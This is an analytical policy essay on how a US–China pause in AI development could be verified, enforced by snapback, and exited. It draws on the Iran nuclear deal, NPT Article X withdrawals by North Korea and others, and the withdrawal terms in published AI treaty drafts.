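*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both agree to pause, but the follower secretly continues. It does its own research and also learns from the leader, and that learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Learning from the leader helps less as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. However, Gan assumes that both countries keep doubling their computing power every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up in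 less time.

| Month of the pause in which the secret programme starts | Months it needs to catch up with the paused leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Release can preserve the leader's position only if the leader detects the follower's programme and restarts its own before the follower catches up. In the example, China started in month 6 and inspectors found out in month 12. By Gan's figures, the United States would then have just over four months to confirm the finding and restart its laboratories. If the inspectors had needed 11 months, China would already have overtaken it. The margin is smaller between closer rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it starts on the first day.

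Gan also asks how likely detection must be to deter cheating. With his illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough, because a cheat who is caught loses the benefits of the pause and ends up in a race. That low threshold is encouraging for inspectors, but at that detection rate a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which is far too often for anyone who thinks a single successful breakout could be catastrophic.

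The threat of release deters cheating only if the other side would carry it out, and restarting means joining a race and accepting its risks. In Gan's main example, the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if one country advances and 40 percent if both do, and the paused country still prefers to restart. Gan also uses the much higher risks in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A race that begins at the start of the pause then has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused, and the follower knows it. In this case, no amount of monitoring deters cheating until about six months into the pause, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

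The government that takes the risks of AI most seriously may have the least believable threat to resume development. This matters most if its rival is less worried.

Gan counts the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes it. But in the same model, a leader that ignores the cheating and waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, before the follower does. This is because the follower, once in front, has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow. How urgently the leader needs to be released from the pause depends on whether a country could use a temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling its rival's computer networks.

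### What a snapback cannot bring back

When Western governments lifted sanctions on Iran, they gave up a penalty they could later reimpose. In an AI pause, each party also gives up its own progress for as long as the pause lasts. Releasing American laboratories from the pause would let them resume work from where they stopped, but China would keep the six months it had gained.

The secret model would also be hard to get rid of. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit on ordinary storage drives, so deleting them in front of inspectors would not prove that China had kept no copy. Even if China deleted every copy, its researchers would remember which methods worked, so a second attempt would probably take less time than the first.

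Published methods are harder still to contain, because they reach everyone. The MIRI draft tries to prevent their spread by banning some AI research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs gives an example of how little one party's restraint can achieve when others have the same capability. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability that prompted the order in rival systems.

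### Breakout time

Since a snapback cannot reverse most of these losses, the parties would want to catch a cheat before it reached a dangerous capability. Arms-control experts use the term breakout time for how long a party would need, once it stopped complying, to get from what the agreement permits to the dangerous capability. The Iran deal's limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials had put the figure at two to three months. Since a complaint could bring the sanctions back in 65 days, a one-year breakout time gave inspectors time to notice a violation and governments time to decide how to respond.

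In September 2026, shortly before the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, a proposal published online applied this idea to AI. It would set the cap low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones, meaning systems that could improve themselves without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. This is longer than Iran's one year because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain. If the parties aim for three years and their estimate is badly wrong, they may still have one year.

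Meeting this target would require more than a halt. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing development at today's level would leave too little time. It suggests destroying the weights of some of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6. That would not push the starting point back very far because, by its estimate, the best models anyone can download are only six to eight months behind the leading private ones. The parties could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing each country fewer chips.

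The argument for such a low cap rests on the premise that progress speeds up as the permitted level rises, because better models help researchers build the next ones. Gan's model includes the same effect. At full speed, his leading country takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with about 15 months spent on the first half of that distance and three on the second. By his equations, the breakout time would be 18 months with a cap at the start of the scale, about seven with a cap a quarter of the way up, and about three with a cap halfway up.

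Those numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the strongest models make research ten times as fast for the same computing power, and they are not evidence for it. Without that assumption, but with the same 18 months in total, the second half would take nearly seven months instead of three. It would still be faster than the first half because the country would have more chips by then. A pause that limited each side's stock of chips could prevent this part of the acceleration. Nobody has measured how large the rest would be, and "halfway" on a scale of AI capability has no agreed meaning.

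The proposal contrasts AI with uranium, arguing that having half the material for a bomb does not help a country produce the other half faster. That is true of quantity, but enrichment also gets easier toward the end. Uranium enriched to 20 percent has already had roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, which is a good reason to set a limit as low as 3.67 percent. AI therefore differs from uranium less than the proposal suggests. Measurement is a harder problem, because inspectors in Iran could calculate a breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile, and no such formula exists for AI.

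### Triggers and false alarms

Someone has to decide that a breach has occurred, and the quickest method is to let any party do so alone, as resolution 2231 nearly did. In a pause with only two parties, adding a vote that could stop the snapback would help only if other countries took part in it. If only the two parties voted and the pause ended unless both chose to continue it, either could end it alone. If it ended only when both agreed, a party that cheated could keep the other bound.

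The parties could instead refer the evidence to a panel of experts from several countries. A panel would make it harder for a government to invent a breach, but it would take time. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. A one-month delay before the injured party can restart brings that date forward to month 15, and a two-month delay to month 11. The exact dates come from invented payoffs, but the example shows why a panel on AI would have to decide faster than an ordinary international tribunal.

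The parties would also have to trust the panel. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that technical monitoring cannot replace trust between states. Monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an observable rule, he says, but the parties still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the body that settles disputes. This is a fair objection to any claim that verification needs no trust, but a weaker objection to panels, since governments already accept the IAEA's findings about most countries without trusting each other.

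The case for a second opinion is strongest when alarms can be wrong. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but a real monitoring system would sometimes mistake a lost shipment of chips or unusual electricity use for a secret programme. The example below uses made-up numbers to show the effect of false alarms.

Suppose that both parties comply fully, but each has a 5 percent chance per quarter of setting off a false alarm. If a single alarm ends the pause, the pause has a 9.75 percent chance of ending each quarter (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) and lasts about 10 quarters on average, or two and a half years. Now suppose that a second check follows each alarm and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in five. Each party's chance of a confirmed false alarm falls to 1 percent per quarter, and the pause lasts about 50 quarters on average, or more than 12 years. The chance that it survives for five years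 rises from 13 percent to 67 percent.

The second check would help this much only if it used different evidence, because analysts who looked again at the same satellite images would tend to repeat the same mistake. A second check would also sometimes clear a party that had cheated.

Even a confirmed alarm might be false. Suppose a party has a 2 percent chance of running a secret programme in a given quarter, and monitoring would catch half of these programmes. With the same rate of false alarms, only about one alarm in six would be real. If the second check confirmed nine out of ten real programmes, a confirmed alarm would still be slightly more likely to be false than real. When cheating is rare, most alarms are false, so ending the pause after every confirmed one would be a poor policy.

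The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting. That would be true if suspicion counted as proof, but a pause could survive suspicion if the agreement gave the parties a way to respond other than leaving.

### Responses short of ending the pause

Parties to a pause could cheat in small ways or large ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes conduct ranging from refusing an inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. An agreement could match its response to the severity of the violation.

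| What the monitors find | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Missing chips, or a refused inspection | Extra inspections within days, while the pause continues |
| A confirmed run slightly above the cap | The violator deletes the model and accepts closer monitoring |
| A confirmed run far above the cap | The other parties may train a model of the same size (a matching partial release) |
| Repeated large runs, or a refusal to cooperate | Suspension of the pause, then termination if the parties cannot settle the matter |

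In the example, the United States could use a matching partial release. If the Chinese run took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap in the MIRI draft, American developers could carry out one run of that size and then have to stop again. This would give the United States back some of what it had lost without starting an unlimited race. The match would be rough, since China might have used better methods and got more from the same amount of computation. Both countries would also end up with stronger models than the cap was meant to allow, which would shorten the breakout time for any later violation.

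Matching is also a weak deterrent by itself. In Gan's model, governments are deterred from cheating because, if caught, they end up in a race that is worse for them than the pause. A government would risk little by cheating if the worst outcome were that its rival caught up. The agreement would also need to make the violator lose something, for instance by requiring it to close the data centre and hand over the chips.

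Suspension would be more severe, but the parties could keep their inspectors in place and agree on a date to review the suspension. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover from a violation that had not given the violator too large an advantage, especially if the violator accepted more intrusive inspections for a time. They also acknowledge that this could fail, because once one secret data centre was found, everyone would wonder how many others there were.

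### Holding keys to each other's chips

All of these responses depend on governments acting after a breach. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme that would build the response into AI chips. Each chip would work with a tamper-resistant processor that checked whether a computation complied with agreed rules. The main parties would each hold a cryptographic key, and all of them would have to sign any change to the rules. The rules would expire, perhaps every three months, and if the parties did not renew them, the chip would stop working or switch to a restricted mode.

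Requiring operating licences for chips resembles a snapback, since the chips stop by default unless the parties act. Governments could also penalise a violator by withholding licences for particular chips, including those it had already received or claimed to have lost, which a sales ban cannot affect.

A party could try to extract concessions from the others by refusing to renew the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules, but with only two parties, a majority means both of them. If either could extend the rules alone, it might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep the old ones on some of its own chips. If both had to sign, each could shut down the other's AI industry by refusing.

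Locked chips would also make it harder for an injured party to respond. If China found a way around the locks, the United States would need China's signature to unlock its own chips, or would have to break the locks. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because the injured party could respond at once. But both sides would keep many unrestricted chips, which could lead to a sudden and dangerous race if the agreement collapsed.

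If the pause is worth 1 to each side and losing the race is worth 0, cheating first is worthwhile only when *W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* is greater than 1. Here *W* is the value of winning, *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, *q* would have to be above about 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, it would have to be above only about 56 percent, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much the leaders want to win.

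The parties could deter violations by putting each other's hardware at risk, without needing tamper-proof chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a US–China agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. *5 Plan A scenarios* explains that under the proposal's "Plan A", both countries would concentrate computing power in countries outside the agreement, where their armed forces could watch it. A party that broke the agreement would risk losing its data centres. However, each government would have to put its most valuable computers within reach of its main rival.

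None of these schemes is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most verification methods would need years of research, although engineers could probably design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher said in 2025 that current chips were not secure enough to resist a state that owned them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such controls as technically feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Friedman says Plan A would also require declarations and retrofits covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power.

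Inspectors could start with simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart point out that if governments let inspectors in, they could immediately count the chips in known data centres and install cameras. The two recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Scher estimates that only about three factories make the main component of advanced AI chips. Small data centres would still be hard to find.

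The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Even if the two governments started work on the secure processor in early 2027, they would probably not have a tested design until late 2028, and would then have to install it in chips already in use.

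## The withdrawal clause in Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Snapback starts with an allegation that a party has broken an agreement. A state may also want to leave an agreement that the others are keeping, and arms-control treaties usually allow this through a withdrawal clause. The most disputed such clause is Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties.

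The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their weapons but obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. All the other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. A conference made the treaty permanent in 1995, so a state that wants to be free of its promises has to withdraw under Article X.

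### What a departing state has to do

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lets a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

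Under the clause, each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". A state can therefore leave without anyone's consent, which it might need under the Vienna Convention's default rules.

The phrase "extraordinary events" seems to bar a state from leaving just because the treaty has become burdensome or a new government dislikes it. However, the treaty does not define the phrase or give examples, and the test is easier to meet than the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances, because the events can be ones that governments foresaw. Discovering that a neighbour was secretly building a bomb would qualify, even if everyone had suspected it for years.

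The events must also relate to the subject matter of the treaty, which covers nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear energy, so a trade dispute would not count. An invasion by a neighbour without nuclear weapons is a harder case, because it could endanger a country's existence without involving nuclear matters. "Supreme interests" presumably means something close to national survival, but the treaty does not define that term either.

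The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty already had nearly the same withdrawal wording and the same three months' notice. The NPT added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to state reasons. These additions gave other governments a statement to respond to and a body that could meet to discuss it, but three months is only a quarter of the Vienna Convention's default notice period of twelve months.

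### Who judges the reasons

The words "if it decides" in Article X leave the departing state to judge whether it has grounds to withdraw. The article gives no role to a court, an expert panel or a vote of the members, and the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes over that judgement. The Security Council receives the notice of withdrawal, but the treaty gives it no power to accept or reject it.

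Lawyers disagree about whether this leaves the decision entirely to the withdrawing state. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that it could review whether measures were "necessary" under a treaty. It contrasted that wording with a clause in a trade agreement covering whatever a state "considers necessary". Article X is closer to the trade clause, but in a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the Court held that a state with this kind of discretion must still use it in good faith. On that view, a state could not lawfully leave the NPT over events it had invented or that plainly had nothing to do with nuclear matters.

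The good-faith reading seems better, since otherwise the words about extraordinary events would have no legal effect. In practice it changes little, because no court could hear the case unless both sides accepted its jurisdiction, and the withdrawal would take effect after three months. Other governments can say that the reasons are inadequate. The Security Council can act under the UN Charter if it finds a threat to international peace, whether or not the withdrawal is lawful, but a permanent member can veto any action.

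### North Korea's notices of 1993 and 2003

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It joined in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement with the IAEA into force until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had declared. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste.

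North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. It cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and the conduct of the IAEA, which it accused of acting for Washington. On 1 April, the treaty's three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter, but did not claim that their doubts made the notice invalid. The same day, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In May, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no penalty.

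American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York. On 11 June, the day before its withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea said it had suspended the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. In a joint statement, the United States gave assurances against the threat and use of force. In October 1994, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium reactors in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The three-month notice period had given both sides a deadline for negotiating, but North Korea could still threaten to withdraw again.

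The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme and the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect immediately, arguing that it had used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

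The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but it has no rule for suspending one. Lawyers can therefore interpret North Korea's actions in three ways.

- If a state may stop the clock and restart it, North Korea left on 11 January 2003.
- If the suspension of 1993 amounted to a revocation, the announcement of 2003 was a new notice and North Korea left on 10 April 2003.
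- If its reasons or its notices did not meet the conditions of Article X, North Korea never left, and every nuclear test since then has broken the treaty.

The first two dates were only three months apart, but other governments were supposed to respond in that time, and they did little. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February. The Council met on 9 April, the day before the longer period would have run out, and took no action because China and Russia opposed it.

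The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. Its resolution demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty. Retracting an announcement would not normally undo a withdrawal that had already taken effect, so the first demand implied that North Korea was still a party, while the second implied that it had left. This wording suited governments that disagreed about whether North Korea had left the treaty.

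The other parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chair kept the country's nameplate himself so that they would not have to decide, and later meetings did much the same. If they had decided that North Korea had left, they would have endorsed its one-day notice. If they had decided that it was still a member, the treaty would have had a member that openly builds nuclear weapons.

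### Proposals to make leaving harder

The events of 2003 showed that a state could join the treaty, import nuclear technology as a member in good standing, learn how to produce weapons material and then leave on three months' notice. France and Germany circulated papers on this problem in 2004, and the European Union put forward proposals at the 2005 review conference, one of a series normally held every five years to discuss how the treaty is working. The United States and several of its allies supported the same ideas, which fall under three headings.

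Reformers proposed that a state remain responsible after withdrawal for any breach of the treaty it committed while a member. This is already the general rule for treaties, but they wanted it stated in advance so that a government could not hope to escape a finding of breach by withdrawing.

Suppliers could write into their export contracts that a state leaving the treaty must return, dismantle or keep under inspection any nuclear material and equipment it obtained for peaceful purposes while a member.

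Under proposals for automatic review, the Security Council would meet as soon as it received a withdrawal notice and examine the stated reasons. Some versions added an immediate inspection to check whether the departing state had complied with the treaty until then.

In September 2009, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1887. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged suppliers to insist on a right to the return of their exports. The resolution did not require suppliers to do so, and it could not make the Council's members agree on a response to a withdrawal.

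Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that includes Iran, opposed attempts to go further through the review conferences. They argued that withdrawal was a sovereign right and that nobody should rewrite it in the name of interpretation. Many also resented a campaign to tighten the duties of states without nuclear weapons while the five nuclear powers were slow to disarm. The 2010 conference's final document therefore recorded the reformers' views as those of "numerous" states instead of adopting them as a common position. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, for unrelated reasons.

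A review conference could not have changed Article X in any case, and the 1968 wording still stands. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member board. It comes into force once the same combination has ratified it, which with about 190 parties means at least 96 ratifications. Even then it binds only the states that have ratified it, so the governments it was meant to constrain could keep an easy exit by not ratifying.

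This is why the reformers chose measures that work without an amendment. Of these, the return of equipment is probably the most useful against a country that depends on foreign suppliers and the least useful against one that builds its own. North Korea made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so no supplier could have demanded it back.

### Iran's threat to leave in 2026

Iran could become the second state to use Article X. When UN sanctions returned in 2025, its president ruled out leaving the treaty over them, but the war that began on 28 February 2026 strengthened the case for withdrawal in Tehran. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported that Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, announced a withdrawal bill on 28 March. The bill would also have repealed the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal and endorsed cooperation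 on civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* names members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS as possible partners. Parliament was not sitting because of the war, so the bill did not advance at the time.

The IAEA's board revived the issue on 9 September by passing a resolution from Britain, France, Germany and the United States to refer Iran to the Security Council. According to Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 23 members voted for it, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. The last of the 35 members could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades*. The referral followed the board's finding in June 2025 that Iran had not complied with its obligations, after a long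 investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

Iran denied any violation. Its foreign ministry blamed the lack of inspections on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention research organisation, told the AFP news agency that the referral was "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action in the Council. The referral passed the IAEA's board because neither country has a veto there.

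Within days, 130 of the 290 members of Iran's parliament signed a statement calling for withdrawal. As Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reported, they invoked Article X and gave four reasons:

1. International bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear facilities.
2. Enemies had attacked and sabotaged those facilities and killed nuclear scientists.
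3. Iran had not received the civilian benefits that the treaty promises.
4. Other governments had used IAEA inspections for spying and political pressure.

The attacks are the strongest of these grounds. They are recent and extraordinary, they directly concern nuclear sites, and Iran can plausibly say that they endanger the country. North Korea's 1993 complaint about a military exercise was much further from the treaty's subject. The claim about civilian benefits is weaker because it describes a long-standing grievance, not an event. The lawmakers also described the treaty as an exchange of non-proliferation for the "rights and security" of its members, but its articles protect only the rights and do not guarantee members protection from attack.

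On 20 September, lawmakers submitted another withdrawal bill labelled "triple-urgency", which puts it on the fastest track. According to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, the speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had to approve it before debate could begin. By October, lawmakers had signed ten such proposals. Even if parliament had passed one immediately and the government had given notice the same day, Iran would have remained a member until late December.

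Parliament does not appear to have the final word. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security committee, said on 23 November that the bills were ready and that members would urgently pass one, but only once the country's leadership had decided to leave (TASS, cited in Vesti.bg, 2026). The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, had called on 12 November for the authorities to consider withdrawal. Also on 23 November, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that nobody had informed the ministry of any decision. He said Iran was still a party and was fulfilling its obligations, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* found no sign that Iran had sent a notice, and none had become public by early December.

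Baghaei's claim that Iran was fulfilling its obligations is hard to reconcile with the inspections, which in November were still limited to the Bushehr power plant. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Iran told the IAEA that inspections elsewhere could not resume until the American military threat had ended. Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the war of June 2025.

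Iran has thus stopped meeting a central obligation without leaving the treaty. Formal withdrawal would still matter because it would end Iran's promise not to build a bomb and remove the legal basis for most inspections. But Iran already has some of the practical freedom of withdrawal, and by staying it can still use the threat to leave as a bargaining tool. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision would depend on American behaviour. By November he was linking withdrawal to any resumption of the fighting, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

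In an article summarised in Persian by the news site Tabnak, Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that Iran should stay in the treaty. He accepts that its critics have a point about double standards, and he notes that North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has since faced sanctions but no military attack. But he warns that leaving to build a bomb would invite attacks before Iran had a usable weapon, let alone a force that could survive a first strike and retaliate. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Moscow had no interest in Iran leaving, according to the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda.

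None of the reformers' three measures would put much pressure on Iran. It would remain liable for the breaches the IAEA has found, but it already ignores the sanctions other governments impose over those breaches. Russia could ask for the return of the fuel it supplied to the Bushehr power plant, but Iran's enrichment plants use centrifuges made in Iran. The Security Council could review a withdrawal notice within hours and still do nothing, as it did in April 2003.

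### Two American exits under the same formula

The United States has used the supreme-interests formula to leave two arms-control treaties with Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would risk a nuclear attack if it could not defend itself against retaliation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Both treaties' withdrawal clauses were almost identical to Article X, but required six months' notice to the other side and none to the Security Council.

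| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| American notice | 13 December 2001 | 2 February 2019 |
| Withdrawal took effect | 13 June 2002 | 2 August 2019 |
| Stated reason | Hostile states and terrorists were seeking long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction | Russia had developed and deployed a missile, the 9M729, that the treaty prohibited |
| Russian response | Called the decision a mistake, and dropped the START II arms-reduction treaty a day after the withdrawal took effect | Denied the violation, accused the United States of its own, and suspended the treaty too |
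| What the United States did next | Began building a missile-defence site in Alaska within days | Tested a ground-launched missile that would have been illegal, 16 days later |

When President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001, he cited threats from countries outside the treaty, chiefly North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and from terrorist groups after the attacks of 11 September. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. A two-party treaty could not address these threats, and Russia had refused to amend it enough to allow the defences Washington wanted. The case shows how broadly a state can interpret "extraordinary events". Other countries' missile programmes had developed gradually, and Bush had promised to build a missile defence during his election campaign, before the attacks that his notice cited.

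The INF case began as a dispute about compliance, with the United States first publicly accusing Russia of a violation in 2014. In December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and the two sides met in Geneva in January without resolving the dispute. Russia displayed the disputed missile's canister and said that the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's lower limit of 500. The United States rejected this, and no neutral body could settle the matter because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. President Trump had also complained that China, which was never a party, was free to build such missiles. The United States therefore had two possible reasons to withdraw, the alleged breach and China's advantage, and it did not have to show which one had motivated its notice.

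The United States did not reconsider either withdrawal during the notice period. In 2002, Bush and Vladimir Putin used the six months to finish a new treaty on cutting the number of deployed warheads, which softened the effect on relations. Some members of Congress sued to stop the withdrawal, but a judge dismissed the case. In 2019, the United States suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice, relying on the rule that a material breach allows the injured party to stop performing. In March, the Pentagon said it would begin making parts for missiles that the treaty banned, and the first test followed in August.

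A long notice period thus protects the remaining party only if the departing party has not alleged a breach. A government that alleges a breach and announces its withdrawal can stop complying immediately, without waiting for the notice period to end.

North Korea reversed its decision to withdraw during its notice period in 1993, while the United States did not in 2002 or 2019. The most likely explanation is that North Korea wanted something Washington could offer, such as security assurances and energy, whereas Washington wanted the weapons the treaties prohibited. Russia could have kept the INF Treaty alive only by giving up a missile it said was legal.

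When North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, the treaty remained in force among the other parties. The ABM and INF treaties ended as soon as the United States left, because Russia was the only other party that mattered and had no reason to restrain itself alone. A pause between the United States and China would likewise end if either country withdrew.

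## Withdrawal terms for an AI pause

Published drafts for an AI pause use the supreme-interests formula from these arms-control treaties, but they differ on how long a withdrawing party must wait and what, if anything, it must give up.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early example of withdrawal terms. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit MIRI chose two years later. Its Article XIII is close to the NPT's withdrawal clause but requires twice as much notice. A departing state would send the UN Secretary-General a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision and could leave six months after the notice arrived. The clause sets no other conditions, so the state could keep all its chips and spend the six months building data centres, provided that it trained nothing above the cap.

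### A duty to disarm before leaving

Article XV of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues doubles the notice again, to 12 months. During that year, the departing state would have to help the others certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It would also have to move all its "covered chip clusters" and advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country, to a place the agreement's Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently. The Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China.

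A covered cluster is any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The duty would therefore apply far beyond frontier developers, to data centres that run existing models for hospitals or banks. The agreement permits those data centres while the state remains a member.

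A state that left could still face action by the other parties. Article XII of the draft allows them to take "protective actions" against anyone, member or not, if there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. These range from sabotaging computer systems to destroying AI hardware by military force, which the draft treats as a last resort. The Council would review each action, and any party could complain that another had misused the article. A state that had left could not, because only parties can use the dispute procedure.

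Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal" because one country's exit to race for superintelligence could lead others to follow. They cite the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for the one-year notice period and contrast it with the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90 days. They acknowledge that the duty to disarm goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. Even the proposals to make leaving the NPT harder covered only imported nuclear goods, whereas under Article XV a withdrawing country would also give up chips it had made itself.

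The precedent cited for acting against a state after it has left is the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006. This precedent is not enough to support Article XII of the draft, because the Council acted under the UN Charter, while Article XII would let the parties use force on their own authority. The Charter prevails over other treaties where they conflict, so an AI agreement could not legalise an attack that the Charter forbids. The draft relies on the right of self-defence but extends it to pre-emptive action, an extension that many governments reject.

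The withdrawal terms have barely changed between versions. An earlier *Article XV*, written for a treaty instead of an "agreement", had the same 12-month period and duties but gave oversight to a central agency. The 2025 version splits oversight between a technical body and the members of the Executive Council, so if the United States left, Chinese officials could supervise the dismantling of American data centres. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 contains no new exit terms. It includes only the main text and refers readers to the full paper for the articles.

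### Would a great power sign?

Withdrawing from a treaty normally restores a state's freedom to act. Under Article XV, a state that completed withdrawal would be less able to use AI than when it joined, and less able than the remaining members. Critics can fairly say that a state which must disarm in order to leave has no real right to leave, and that no great power would sign on those terms. By joining, the state would also have declared its chips and gathered them into a few monitored sites, where they would be easier to seize or bomb than if it had stayed out. The Soviet Union refused a comparable loss of control in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear activities, with no national veto over punishing violators.

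Finke adds a reason why strict exit terms could backfire. Governments' views of AI are likely to change faster than their views on most subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. He argues that they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. On this view, closing the legal exit would lead some governments to cheat secretly instead of withdrawing, which would give the other parties no warning.

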